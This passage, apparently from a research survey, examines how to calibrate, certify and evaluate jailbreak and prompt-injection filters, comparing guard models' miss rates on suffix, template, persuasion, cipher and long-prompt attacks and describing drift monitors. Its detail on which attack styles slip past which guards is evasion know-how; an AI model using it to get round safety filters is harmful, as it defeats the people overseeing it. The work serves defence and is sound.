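
A guarantee about new styles needs a calibration set in which the sampled units are styles. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) develops the statistics for grouped data, such as predicting for a pupil from a new classroom after sampling pupils from several others. Pupils in one classroom resemble each other, so 200 pupils from a few classrooms give less information about a new classroom than 200 pupils from 200 classrooms.

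The method requires the groups to be exchangeable with each other, and the members within each group to be exchangeable too. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that this is weaker than the ordinary requirement that all the individual observations be exchangeable. The method gives every group the same total weight, however many members it has, and reserves one more share for the new group.

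Lee and colleagues don't discuss jailbreaks, so what follows is an illustration of their rule and not one of their results. With attack styles as groups and K styles in the calibration set, the condition on the threshold becomes

(sum over the K styles of the share of that style's samples missed + 1) ÷ (K + 1) ≤ α

With a 5% target and 19 styles, the sum must be zero, so the filter must catch every sample of every style. With fewer than 19 styles, the only way to meet the target is to block everything. With 39 styles, the sum can be as high as 1, so the filter could miss every sample of one style or half the samples of two. With a 1% target, the filter must block everything unless there are at least 99 styles.

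The 199 samples with one universal perturbation count as a single style. The left side is then at least 1 ÷ 2, so the lowest target the developer could promise for a new style is 50%. Adding more requests with the same perturbation wouldn't lower it.

Collecting 19 styles is not hard, since Kirch and colleagues used 35 attack methods, but drawing them independently is difficult. Some techniques in *DARWIN*'s pool were variants of others, and two ciphers that differ by one step hardly count as two independent draws. Attackers also invent styles in response to defences, so the next style doesn't come from the same pool as the last 19.

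Even if the assumption held, the 5% would be an average over styles. The filter might miss 5% of the attacks in every new style, or it might catch every attack in 19 out of 20 new styles and miss every attack in the twentieth. In the second case, an attacker who keeps trying new styles will eventually find the one that always works.

### Separate limits for separate kinds of attack

An average miss rate can also hide failures on a rare attack style. If nine of the 199 calibration attacks use that style, the filter can miss all nine, catch the rest and still meet the 5% target. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. If one kind of input makes up a share p of the total, an overall error limit of α allows an error rate as high as α ÷ p on that kind.

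Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to meet several targets at once by computing a threshold for each and using the strictest. A developer could do this for each known attack style. If the calibration set has at least 19 samples of each style, the average miss rate would then be at most 5% on every known style, and therefore on any mix of them. This guarantee does not cover new styles.

Rahman and colleagues tested ways to set the thresholds of a filter for AI agents that act by calling tools. An agent that pays an invoice fills in fields such as the account and the amount, and an attacker may hide text in an email to make it fill in a different account. The filter scores each field by how much more its value resembles the untrusted text than the user's request, and lets the value through if the score is low enough. The researchers used conformal risk control to set a separate threshold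 for each type of field, and compared this with a fixed threshold modelled on an earlier defence called PACT.

The goal was to let through at most 2% of attacker-planted values in fields that set where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account. In the hardest test, the attacker chose the least detectable of several successful injections, from attack families absent from the calibration data. The fixed threshold let through 3.6% to 6.5% of these values, and the separate conformal thresholds let through 0.0%.

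To find out which ingredient mattered, the researchers calibrated four versions of the filter on one set of conditions and ran them on eight others, with different models or attacks:

| Thresholds | Conditions within the 2% limit | Worst rate of planted values let through |
|---|---|---|
| One for all fields, fixed | 66% | 2.9% |
| One for all fields, conformal | 58% | 5.2% |
| One per type of field, fixed | 100% | 0.0% |
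| One per type of field, conformal | 100% | 0.0% |

The improvement came from the separate thresholds. The conformal correction added nothing, as one would expect when the new attacks aren't exchangeable with the calibration data. The correction did help after the researchers recalibrated on the new conditions. Separate conformal thresholds then met the limit in 97.5% of conditions, compared with 89.4% for separate fixed thresholds.

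The protection greatly reduced the number of tasks agents completed. With no defence, they completed 35.1% of their tasks. When the system rejected every suspicious tool call, they completed 27.2% with the fixed threshold and 9.9% with the separate conformal thresholds. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so agents couldn't try another route after a rejection. The researchers also excluded attackers who optimise their prompts with gradients, which is how universal suffixes are usually found.

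Recalibration can't fix a score that no longer separates attacks from legitimate fields. When the planted value no longer appeared word for word in the untrusted text, the fixed threshold let through 4.8% of attacks on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating the separate thresholds on these attacks lowered the average to 0.04%, but the filter then interfered with 84% of the legitimate fields.

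Rahman and colleagues also show that if attacks change and the threshold doesn't, the error rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new attacks. If a tenth of the attacks switch to a new style and the rest stay the same, this distance is at most 0.1, so a 5% average miss rate can rise to at most 15%. If all the attacks switch to a style with nothing in common with the old ones, the distance is 1 and the bound is useless.

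### Calibrating on perturbed samples

A developer who expects attackers to perturb their requests can perturb the calibration samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this for a whole set of allowed perturbations. The developer counts a calibration attack as missed if any allowed perturbation would get it past the filter, then applies the usual rule for setting the threshold. This limits the risk when attackers choose a perturbation for each input, and therefore also the risk from every universal perturbation in the set. Calibrating on one universal perturbation limits the risk from that perturbation only.

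The difficulty is finding the worst change for each request. If the search fails to find it, the developer undercounts the attacks that the classifier misses and sets the threshold too high. Wertheizer and colleagues' results on Mistral suggest that searches for text suffixes often fail to find the worst change.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) examines what happens when the perturbations used in calibration are weaker or stronger than those encountered in use. It studies image classifiers that output a set of possible labels, and measures coverage, the probability that the set contains the true label. For a filter, the matching quantity is the share of attacks it blocks.

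Their theory, which holds for small perturbations, shows that coverage rises with the strength of the calibration attack when the attack in use is held fixed. It also applies when a developer doesn't know how strong attacks will be and accepts some deviation from the target, such as 88% to 92% coverage instead of exactly 90%. Coverage then stays within that band for a range of attack strengths. Calibrating on stronger attacks moves this range upwards without changing its width, so the developer gains protection against strong attacks but overshoots the target on weak ones. In a filter, overshooting means blocking more harmless requests than necessary.

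Qian and Xing tested this on four image datasets with two types of network. As the theory predicts, coverage fell as the attack in use grew stronger, and was higher when they had calibrated on a stronger attack. The range of tolerable strengths also widened, which the theory doesn't predict. They made a separate perturbation for each image with a fast one-step search, so a more thorough attacker might have lowered coverage further.

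These results apply to attacks that differ only in strength. A developer can order image perturbations by size, and a filter calibrated at one size will usually do better against smaller ones. A gibberish suffix and a persuasive essay can't be ordered on such a scale, so a developer can't prepare a filter for the essay by calibrating it on a stronger suffix.

### Promises about every change within a radius

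Some methods produce a robustness certificate, a proof that no change within a given distance can alter the classifier's label, so they don't need to search for the worst change. A common one, randomized smoothing, runs the classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. A small change to the input can shift the vote only slightly, so a clear majority proves that the label will hold within some radius. The method typically needs about 2,000 runs of the classifier per input, too many for a filter that has to check every chatbot message.

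Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of this work with a quick check calibrated by conformal risk control:

1. Collect a few hundred unlabelled inputs like those expected in use.
2. Run the expensive certificate on each, and note the inputs whose label it can't guarantee within the chosen radius.
3. Set the quick check's threshold so that it rarely approves noisy copies of those inputs. The limit is strict enough to allow for any change within the radius.
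4. In use, add noise to the input once, run the classifier, and approve the label if the classifier's confidence is above the threshold.

The method limits *false approvals*, in which the check approves an input whose label a change has flipped. The false-approval rate, averaged over future inputs, is at most the target, whichever change within the radius the attacker makes. In a test on photographs with a 5% target, the full certificate approved 70% of images and the quick check approved 56%, with a measured error rate of 2.3%. The check itself took one run of the classifier instead of 1,950.

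Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried the method on text, using a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. An attacker could insert a few tokens anywhere in the article. With one inserted token, 89% of articles passed the full certificate and 71% passed the quick check. With five, those figures fell to 15% and 4.5%. Jailbreaks that set a scene can add whole paragraphs, so certificates of this size would cover very few of them.

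A developer would also need to calibrate on harmful requests alone, because the guarantee is an average over all inputs, and the researchers warn that it doesn't hold for each class or subgroup separately. If the calibration inputs came from ordinary traffic and attacks made up less than 5% of it, the check could falsely approve every attack and still meet a 5% target. Certificates also concern only whether the label is stable. If a filter mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, a certificate can confirm that nearby versions get the same wrong label.

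### Why a radius doesn't suit rewritten text

For images, a perturbation radius has a clear meaning. If no pixel changes by more than a few steps on a scale of 256, a picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the classifier's label should stay the same.

The number of edits to a text is a poor guide to how much its meaning changes. Inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a careful paraphrase can replace every word and keep the request intact. Base64 encoding also preserves the request while changing almost every character. To include the paraphrase or the encoded version, the radius would have to be about as large as the text itself, so it would also include many harmless texts of similar length that the filter should pass. No good filter could give the same label to everything within that radius, so no certificate could exist.

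Radius-based guarantees fit universal suffixes much better than they fit the human-written jailbreaks that the suffixes are supposed to stand in for, because an attacker who adds a suffix leaves the original request in place. A limit on inserted tokens describes that attack well, although the published certificates become rare after a handful of insertions.

### Verifying regions inside the classifier

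Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, start from the same objection and define the region in the classifier's activations instead of in text. They consider classifiers that turn a text into a list of activations x and then compute

score = σ(w · x + b)

where w and b are fixed numbers learned in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. Their method has three steps:

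1. Run known harmful prompts through the classifier and record the final activations.
2. Draw a box around the recorded points, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each activation.
3. Find the lowest score anywhere in the box, and check whether it is above the blocking threshold.

The third step is easy because σ always rises with its input. Each activation's lowest contribution is the smaller of w × l and w × u, and adding these up gives the exact minimum of the weighted sum. For example, suppose b = 0 and two activations have weights 2 and −1. If the first lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter is certain to block every point in the box, including points that no tester has tried.

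Kezins and colleagues applied this to three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and used 10,000 toxic examples to define the boxes. Every box failed because it contained at least one point that the classifier would let through, even when they replaced the single large box with several small ones.

This result is weaker than it sounds, partly because some of the toxic examples used to build the boxes already scored far below the threshold, as low as 0.002. A box drawn around a missed example can't pass. The boxes also contain empty corners that may not correspond to any real text, and the researchers can't turn a failing point back into a prompt. Their method can prove a region is safe, but a failure doesn't identify a working attack.

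They therefore tried a softer version, in which they fitted one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the harmful activations and calculated what share of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. The next table compares this share with the classifiers' errors on 100 toxic and 100 harmless examples, calculated from the reported accuracy figures. The strict threshold is the highest score that catches all 100 toxic examples.

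| Classifier and threshold | Toxic examples missed | Harmless examples blocked | Share of fitted distribution above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced | 14% | 6% | 55% |
| BERT, strict | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| GPT-2, balanced | 15% | 25% | 90% |
| GPT-2, strict | 0% | 83% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 0% | 3% | 80% |

BERT reached 100% only by blocking more than half of the harmless examples. The fitted shares also don't track the measured errors. BERT and GPT-2 missed almost the same number of toxic examples at the balanced threshold, but their shares were 55% and 90%. Llama missed none, and its share was 80%. The calculated shares are exact for the fitted distribution, but that distribution may fit the data poorly. For Llama, the researchers had to ignore correlations between activations because estimating them would have taken far more examples than they had.

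Both versions assume that future harmful prompts will produce activations in the same places as the known ones. The researchers tested this assumption for the boxes on 100 held-out toxic examples. Llama's single box contained only 23% of them, and splitting it into smaller boxes raised this to at most 28%. Even a perfect certificate for those boxes would therefore have left out nearly three-quarters of new examples from the same dataset.

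Jailbreaks would fit the assumption even less well if they moved a guard model's activations towards those of safe prompts, as He and colleagues found they do in language models. A developer could extend the region by adding the activations of prompts that carry universal perturbations. The certificate would then cover the part of the activation space that those perturbations reach, but not attack styles whose activations fall elsewhere.

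## Testing on attacks kept out of training

A developer can estimate how often a safety classifier will miss future attacks by keeping some known attacks out of training and calibration, then measuring how many of them the finished classifier misses. The accuracy of this estimate depends on which attacks the developer holds out.

### Four ways to hold attacks out

The simplest method is a random split. Suppose a collection contains the librarian scene paired with questions about 200 different novels. A random split might put 160 of those prompts in training and 40 in the test. The classifier then meets a scene it already knows with a new question inside it, which is a very mild kind of novelty. The other common splits make larger things new:

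| How the developer splits the samples | What is new in the test | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| At random | The individual prompts | Every technique and every source |
| By attack type | The technique | The harmful requests and the harmless text |
| By dataset | The source, with its topics and formatting | Techniques that other sources also contain |
| By date | Whatever appeared after the cut-off | Older attacks still in circulation |

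*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses two of these splits to test the same detectors, which look for attacks on AI agents. In the random split, every attack technique appears in both training and test, so the paper treats the results as an upper bound on performance. The other split keeps one family of attacks at a time out of training, along with the harmless sessions recorded on the same machines, so that a detector can't score well by recognising the machine.

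Holding out an attack type doesn't always lower a detector's score. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. When the researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, the detector still caught 99.98% of the omitted attacks on average, with no false positives. All four families share the same goal, which probably gives the detector something constant to find. Kirch and colleagues' probes, which often did worse than guessing on an omitted jailbreak, were tested on far more varied techniques.

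The result also depends on how the developer sorts attacks into types. AutoDAN, for example, uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable jailbreak prompts. Wang and colleagues class it as an optimisation attack, along with gibberish suffixes, while Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, classes it as a template attack. A developer who holds out "optimised attacks" would keep AutoDAN out of training under the first scheme but might train on it under the second.

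### Unforeseen attacks on image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem before modern chatbots existed. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) objected in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that researchers usually tested a defence on the same kind of perturbation used to train it. They built a test from six other kinds, including simulated fog, simulated snow and image warping, and asked developers never to train on them.

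To compare attacks of different strengths, they scored a network relative to the best that training could achieve:

score on an attack = 100 × (network's accuracy under the attack ÷ best accuracy of networks trained on that attack)

Both accuracies are sums over six strengths of the attack. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as one trained for that very attack. The table shows networks trained on perturbations that change every pixel by at most a fixed limit:

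| Pixel limit in training | Score on the training attack | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of perturbation helped against the others. But raising the training perturbation limit above 8 reduced protection against unforeseen attacks, even though the score on the training attack kept rising until 16. A developer who tested only on the training attack would have picked the limit of 16 and got a network that did worse against the other attacks than the one trained at 4.

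Adding a second kind of perturbation to training barely helped. Kang and colleagues' best network trained on a single kind averaged 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks. That kind limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. Training on both kinds at once took twice the computation and reached 50.9. The two kinds are mathematically similar, so the second probably added little variety. Networks trained on a given attack typically scored above 80 on it, much higher than even the best general defence.

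### Holding out whole datasets

For text, the most thorough test of this sort is in Fomin (2026), *When Benchmarks Lie*. The study combined 18 public datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, prompt injections and harmless text, totaling about 105,000 samples, and trained linear probes on the activations of four language models. It compared ordinary cross-validation, which splits the samples at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, with a stricter version that tests on one whole dataset after training on all the others.

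On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This means a random harmless text outscored a random attack about once in 250 comparisons in cross-validation, and about once in 11 with the datasets held out. Across the four models, the AUROC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The probes did much worse on some held-out datasets than on average. At its default threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of the harmful requests in one held-out dataset, AdvBench, but only 43% in another, HarmBench. It caught 99% of the attacks in a dataset of injections against AI agents, while the probe on the smallest model caught none of them. When Fomin held out a collection of harmless business emails, the probe flagged 17% of them as attacks.

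Cross-validation scores are so high partly because a probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Seven of the 18 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so recognising one of these 12 is enough to predict the label. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset a text came from, and it was correct 96.6% of the time.

To find features of this kind, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder and compared each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when one dataset was missing:

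retention = lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets)

If a feature that responds to email headers has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe but 0.1 when the email dataset is left out, its retention is 0.05, so the probe relied on it almost entirely because of that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at or below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. Other reasonable cut-offs gave between 14% and 56%.

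Shortcuts don't fully explain the drop. Deleting the 14 shortcuts that Fomin found on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Seven standard remedies also failed, changing held-out performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. One was domain-adversarial training, which, unlike training on attacked prompts, trains a network so that a second classifier can't tell which dataset a text came from. Fomin found no settings at which this method both improved accuracy and gave stable results.

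Another remedy removed the activation directions that best identify datasets. This raised accuracy on one held-out dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to identify attacks.

When a developer trains a classifier on a universal perturbation, every harmful sample contains the same string and no harmless sample does. A classifier that learns only to detect that string will make no mistakes on a test set split at random from the same data. Adding the string to harmless requests as well removes this shortcut. *DARWIN* similarly disguised harmless prompts along with harmful ones.

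The choice of harmless text also matters when setting the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* tested a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmful and 800 harmless reference prompts. A threshold set to block 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions blocked between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model.

Fomin's test uses 18 public datasets, and none of the attacks in them was adapted to the probe. The test therefore measures how well the probe handles data from a new source, not how well it withstands an attacker trying to evade it. It is also too easy if the held-out dataset was collected in a similar way to one used in training.

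### Guard models on public and new prompts

Companies release guard models already trained, so outsiders can't hold anything out of their training. They can only write new prompts and hope the guard has seen nothing like them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guards from several companies on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research.

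Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on public prompts, 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. That 57.2-point drop was the largest, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest, 6.5 points. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise.

The drops partly reflect the new set's smaller share of harmless prompts, as well as the novelty of its attacks. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that labels nearly everything harmless will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it catches new and old attacks equally rarely. Young's totals can be used to work out the share of harmful prompts that each guard caught. The last column gives a range because the totals don't show how many of the ten new harmless prompts a guard got right.

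| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's performance really did collapse, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets.

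The table also shows why a small drop is a poor reason to choose a guard. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts, old or new, and wrongly blocked about a third of the harmless ones. A guard that labelled prompts at random would show no drop. In 11% of its responses, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also answered the prompt instead of labelling it, sometimes producing harmful text. The larger Granite model and Qwen3Guard did no better on new attacks, despite their far higher public scores.

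Qwen3Guard may have done well on the public prompts because it had trained on them, but Young can't prove this. The new prompts may have been harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. The margin of error with 145 prompts is about eight points.

Keeping the requests the same is one way to separate the effect of a new style from that of a harder request. *AdaptiveGuard* disguised the same 100 unsafe prompts in three ways, so the disguises must have caused the drop in the share that LlamaGuard-8B blocked, from 72% to as little as 12%. The test included no harmless prompts in the same disguises, so it doesn't show whether the guard could distinguish them from unsafe ones.

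### Different classifiers fail on different shifts

Kramár and colleagues kept both jailbreaks and very long prompts out of probe training. They drew the harmless prompts for training and testing from different Google products, and set each threshold on a third dataset so that they couldn't tune it to the test data.

Long prompts turned out to be the most damaging change. A long prompt here contains hundreds of thousands of words of computer code with a harmful request somewhere inside. The table shows results for an attention probe, which learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, and for two variants that use only the highest-scoring part of the text:

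| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-message conversations | Harmless long prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe, trained on short texts | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe: highest-scoring short passage | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
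| Attention probe scored by its highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |

Training on long texts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe performed nearly as well without seeing a long text in training, because a harmful passage stands out just as clearly when the rest of the prompt is long. So a developer who works out why a classifier fails can sometimes prepare for a change without samples of it.

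No classifier was best on every test. The last one in the table missed the fewest attacks by a wide margin, but it was useless because it blocked 44% of harmless long prompts. The results on multi-message attacks also show that including samples of an attack type in training isn't always enough. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations of this kind, and most of the probes still missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

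### Splitting by date

A split by date best matches what a developer faces, since a classifier built in March has to deal with April's jailbreaks. The split needs attacks with reliable dates, which most collections lack. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023.

About 900 of the jailbreaks are what remained of a set from online forums after Piet and colleagues relabelled it by hand and discarded most of it. The other 3,000 are simulated uses of the 76 exploits from JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten exploits at random. On average, half the draws favoured exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half favoured those whose votes were rising fastest, to imitate experienced users. They gave each jailbreak its own harmful request so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising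 requests.

The later months therefore contain some new exploits and many repeats of old ones. This is realistic if people copy popular jailbreaks, but it makes the test easier than one with only new techniques. Even so, the miss rate of a detector trained only on the first month rose to 5.5%.

Piet and colleagues found that the detector could keep up by training on its own judgments:

1. Train the detector on one month of data that people have labelled.
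2. Let it label all the prompts that arrive during the next week.
3. Retrain it on everything so far, treating its own labels as correct.
4. Use the new version for the following week, and repeat.

With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests, the detector that was not updated missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period. The self-trained detector missed 0.3%, the same as when people labelled every prompt every week.

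Self-training works only while new jailbreaks look enough like old ones for the current detector to catch them. If the detector misses a new kind, it labels those prompts harmless and then trains on the wrong labels. The method did worse when the detector started from one week of labelled data instead of a month. At a 0.3% false-positive rate, the detector that started from one week missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.4% with monthly retraining, compared with 4.5% for one that never retrained. A smaller language model also gained little from its own labels. In a version where only the final layer could change, self-training made the detector slightly worse.

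### A second detector that tests for reuse

Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which needs no training, for attacks unlike anything in the first detector's training data. It checks whether a prompt contains an exploit that works on other requests. When the language model gives an answer that a moderation tool flags as harmful, the detector separates the exploit from the request and combines it with ten other harmful requests. It runs the resulting prompts on a small language model and counts how many kinds of harm appear in the answers. If it finds five or more, it labels the original prompt a jailbreak.

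In effect, this test measures how universal an exploit is. An ordinary harmful request that slipped through will usually fail it, and so will a jailbreak that works for only one request. At a 1% false-positive rate on the 2023 data, the second detector missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, which was much worse than the self-trained detector.

The order reversed on computer-generated attacks, which the dataset leaves out. Piet and colleagues made 24 general-purpose suffixes with the standard optimisation method, called GCG, and 32 general-purpose AutoDAN prompts. They combined each with 50 harmful requests. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector caught:

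| Attack | Self-trained detector | Detector that tests for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN prompts | 10% | 51% |

A classifier trained on human-written universal jailbreaks was nearly perfect on them for ten months but missed 86% of successful attacks that used universal suffixes. Splitting the collection by date did not reveal this weakness, because every attack in it was human-written. Nobody has published the reverse experiment, which would train a classifier on universal suffixes and test it on human-written jailbreaks.

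### Template and gradient-made attacks

Leong found the same contrast when attackers targeted the classifier itself, a small language model called DeBERTa that had been fine-tuned to label prompts as safe or unsafe. AutoDAN-style template attacks got past it 1% of the time. An attacking language model that reworded requests, and saw the classifier's score after every try, succeeded on about 3% of requests. Suffixes optimised with the classifier's gradients, which show how each change to the text would move the score, succeeded on 47%.

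The templates failed partly because the classifier's training data included similar ones, so the 1% doesn't measure resistance to unfamiliar templates. The gradient attack needs a copy of the classifier, which gave it an advantage over the other attacks, but most users of a commercial chatbot don't have one. The 47% therefore applies to attackers who have obtained the classifier's weights or are attacking a guard that anyone can download.

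Without that access, the suffixes were much less effective. Leong tested Llama Guard 3 on 50 suffixes that had beaten DeBERTa. None got through, so the true success rate is below about 7% with 95% confidence. Shi and colleagues found that altered photographs also rarely fooled a guard other than the one they were made for.

### What a proxy made from one kind can test

The next table compares four classifiers' miss rates on human-style jailbreaks and optimised suffixes. The Llama Guard figures are Zhao and colleagues' results on prompts that had jailbroken Llama 3. The third row shows the reference-prompt detector from *Beyond AUROC*, running on Llama 3, with a threshold meant to block 5% of real users' harmless prompts.

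| Classifier | Human-style jailbreaks missed | Optimised suffixes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Leong's DeBERTa | 1% (templates) | 47% |
| Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector | 0.2% | 88% |
| Reference-prompt detector | 6% | 99.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50% (templates), 93% (persuasion) | 1% |

The rows come from different tests with different false-positive rates, so they can't be used to rank the four classifiers. Within each row, however, the miss rates for the two kinds of attack differ greatly. A developer who tested any of the first three classifiers only on templates, or Llama Guard 3 only on suffixes, would publish a miss rate of a few per cent and overlook a serious weakness.

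Neither kind of attack is reliably harder to detect, so a classifier's miss rate on one is not an upper bound for its miss rate on the other. The two classifiers' results may differ because they learned to look for different things. Llama Guard learned to judge whether a request is harmful, and a suffix leaves the request readable. Piet and colleagues' detector only had to tell 2023's popular exploits from ordinary chat, which it could do from the wording of the exploits alone.

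A filter built around one kind of attack can do even worse. A perplexity filter measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, which makes it good at spotting gibberish. On three of the four models in *Beyond AUROC*, such a filter caught every prompt in one family of optimised suffixes, even with the threshold set for 1% false positives, so a test using only those suffixes would have given it a perfect score. Even at 5% false positives, it caught an average of only 14% to 18% of prompts from the other eleven families.

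Adding suffixes to a classifier's data can also weaken it elsewhere. The researchers replaced 200 of the reference-prompt detector's 800 harmful references with prompts in the style of the suffix attack. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate each time:

| Language model | Suffix attacks caught, ordinary references | Suffix attacks caught, suffix references | Other attacks caught, ordinary references | Other attacks caught, suffix references |
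|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |
| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |

The suffix references gave complete protection against suffixes on two models, but made the detector six or seven points worse on the other attack families. On Mistral, they made it worse at everything. A developer who measured only suffixes would have seen a large improvement on three models and missed the losses on two of them. This detector depends on its reference prompts more directly than a fine-tuned classifier depends on its training data, so the effect may be smaller for fine-tuned classifiers.

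Another drawback of samples built the same way is that a classifier tends to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. On Llama 2, the reference-prompt detector caught 11% of the suffix attacks when it blocked 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it blocked 7.6%. On Mistral, the share it caught ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which reference prompts were randomly chosen. The suffix attacks in these tests get such similar scores that a small shift in the threshold changes the result for all of them at once. A developer may therefore learn little more from hundreds of prompts built around one universal perturbation than from a single prompt.

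The same bunching explains how this detector had an AUROC of 0.92 on the suffix attacks against Llama 3 but missed 99.8% of them. The attacks scored higher than most harmless prompts, but not higher than the top 5%, where the threshold was. For this reason, *Beyond AUROC* recommends reporting the share caught for each attack family at a stated false-positive rate.

A developer who has both suffixes and human-written jailbreaks can train one copy of the classifier without suffixes and test it on suffixes fitted to that copy, then train another without human-written jailbreaks and test it on those. If both copies do well, the classifier has probably learned something common to both kinds of attack. If only one does, the developer knows that the training data should include the kind the weaker copy was tested on, and that a good score on the other kind is little evidence of how well the classifier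 handles this one.

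## Noticing after deployment that the attacks have changed

Proxy attacks can't cover every attack style, so an operator also needs to notice when incoming attacks stop resembling the proxies. Otherwise the classifier can get worse with no visible sign, as did the fixed detector that Piet and colleagues ran on ten months of jailbreaks. Nobody checks most prompts in a live service by hand, so a monitor usually has to work from activations or classifier scores alone.

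### Comparing a stream with every known attack

Qian and colleagues built a monitor called Persist-3 for a stream of attack prompts. They define a *source* as one attack method applied to one language model, so optimised suffixes and human-written jailbreaks against the same model are two sources. Persist-3 tests whether any known source could have produced the recent prompts. It reads the activations of the language model under attack, before the model answers, and works as follows:

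1. Compress each prompt's activations to at most 32 numbers, and record where the prompts from each known source lie.
2. For each new prompt, compute one conformal p-value per known source. This is roughly the share of that source's calibration prompts that lie at least as far from its centre as the new prompt does.
3. Convert each p-value into evidence against the source, −log p.
4. Average the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts.
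5. Take the smallest of these averages.
6. Raise an alarm if the smallest average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

With 199 calibration prompts per source, a prompt that lies further out than all of them has a p-value of 1/200, which gives an evidence value of 5.3. Prompts that come from the source give about 1 on average. The threshold in the main test was 2.56.

The minimum in step 5 prevents false alarms when an attacker uses a known style. Suppose the known sources are suffixes and role-play, and someone sends ten role-play prompts. The average evidence might be 1 against role-play and 4 against suffixes. The minimum is 1, so there is no alarm. Using the largest average would raise an alarm, because role-play prompts are always unusual for suffixes. If the attacker then switches to a cipher, the averages might be 3.5 and 4. The prompts now fit neither known source,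 so the minimum rises to 3.5, which is above the threshold and raises an alarm.

Averaging before taking the minimum means that a single source has to fit all ten prompts. When an attacker switches between two known styles, the last ten prompts briefly include both and fit neither, which can cause a false alarm. In a test on short streams, 507 of 10,640 such switches caused one, always within 11 prompts of the switch.

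Qian and colleagues require three threshold crossings in a row because known sources tend to cross briefly, while new sources tend to stay above the threshold. Ignoring brief crossings lets them set a lower threshold without causing more false alarms. On short streams, the monitor detected 47% of new sources with this rule and 21% when one crossing was enough.

### Why only the last 12 prompts count

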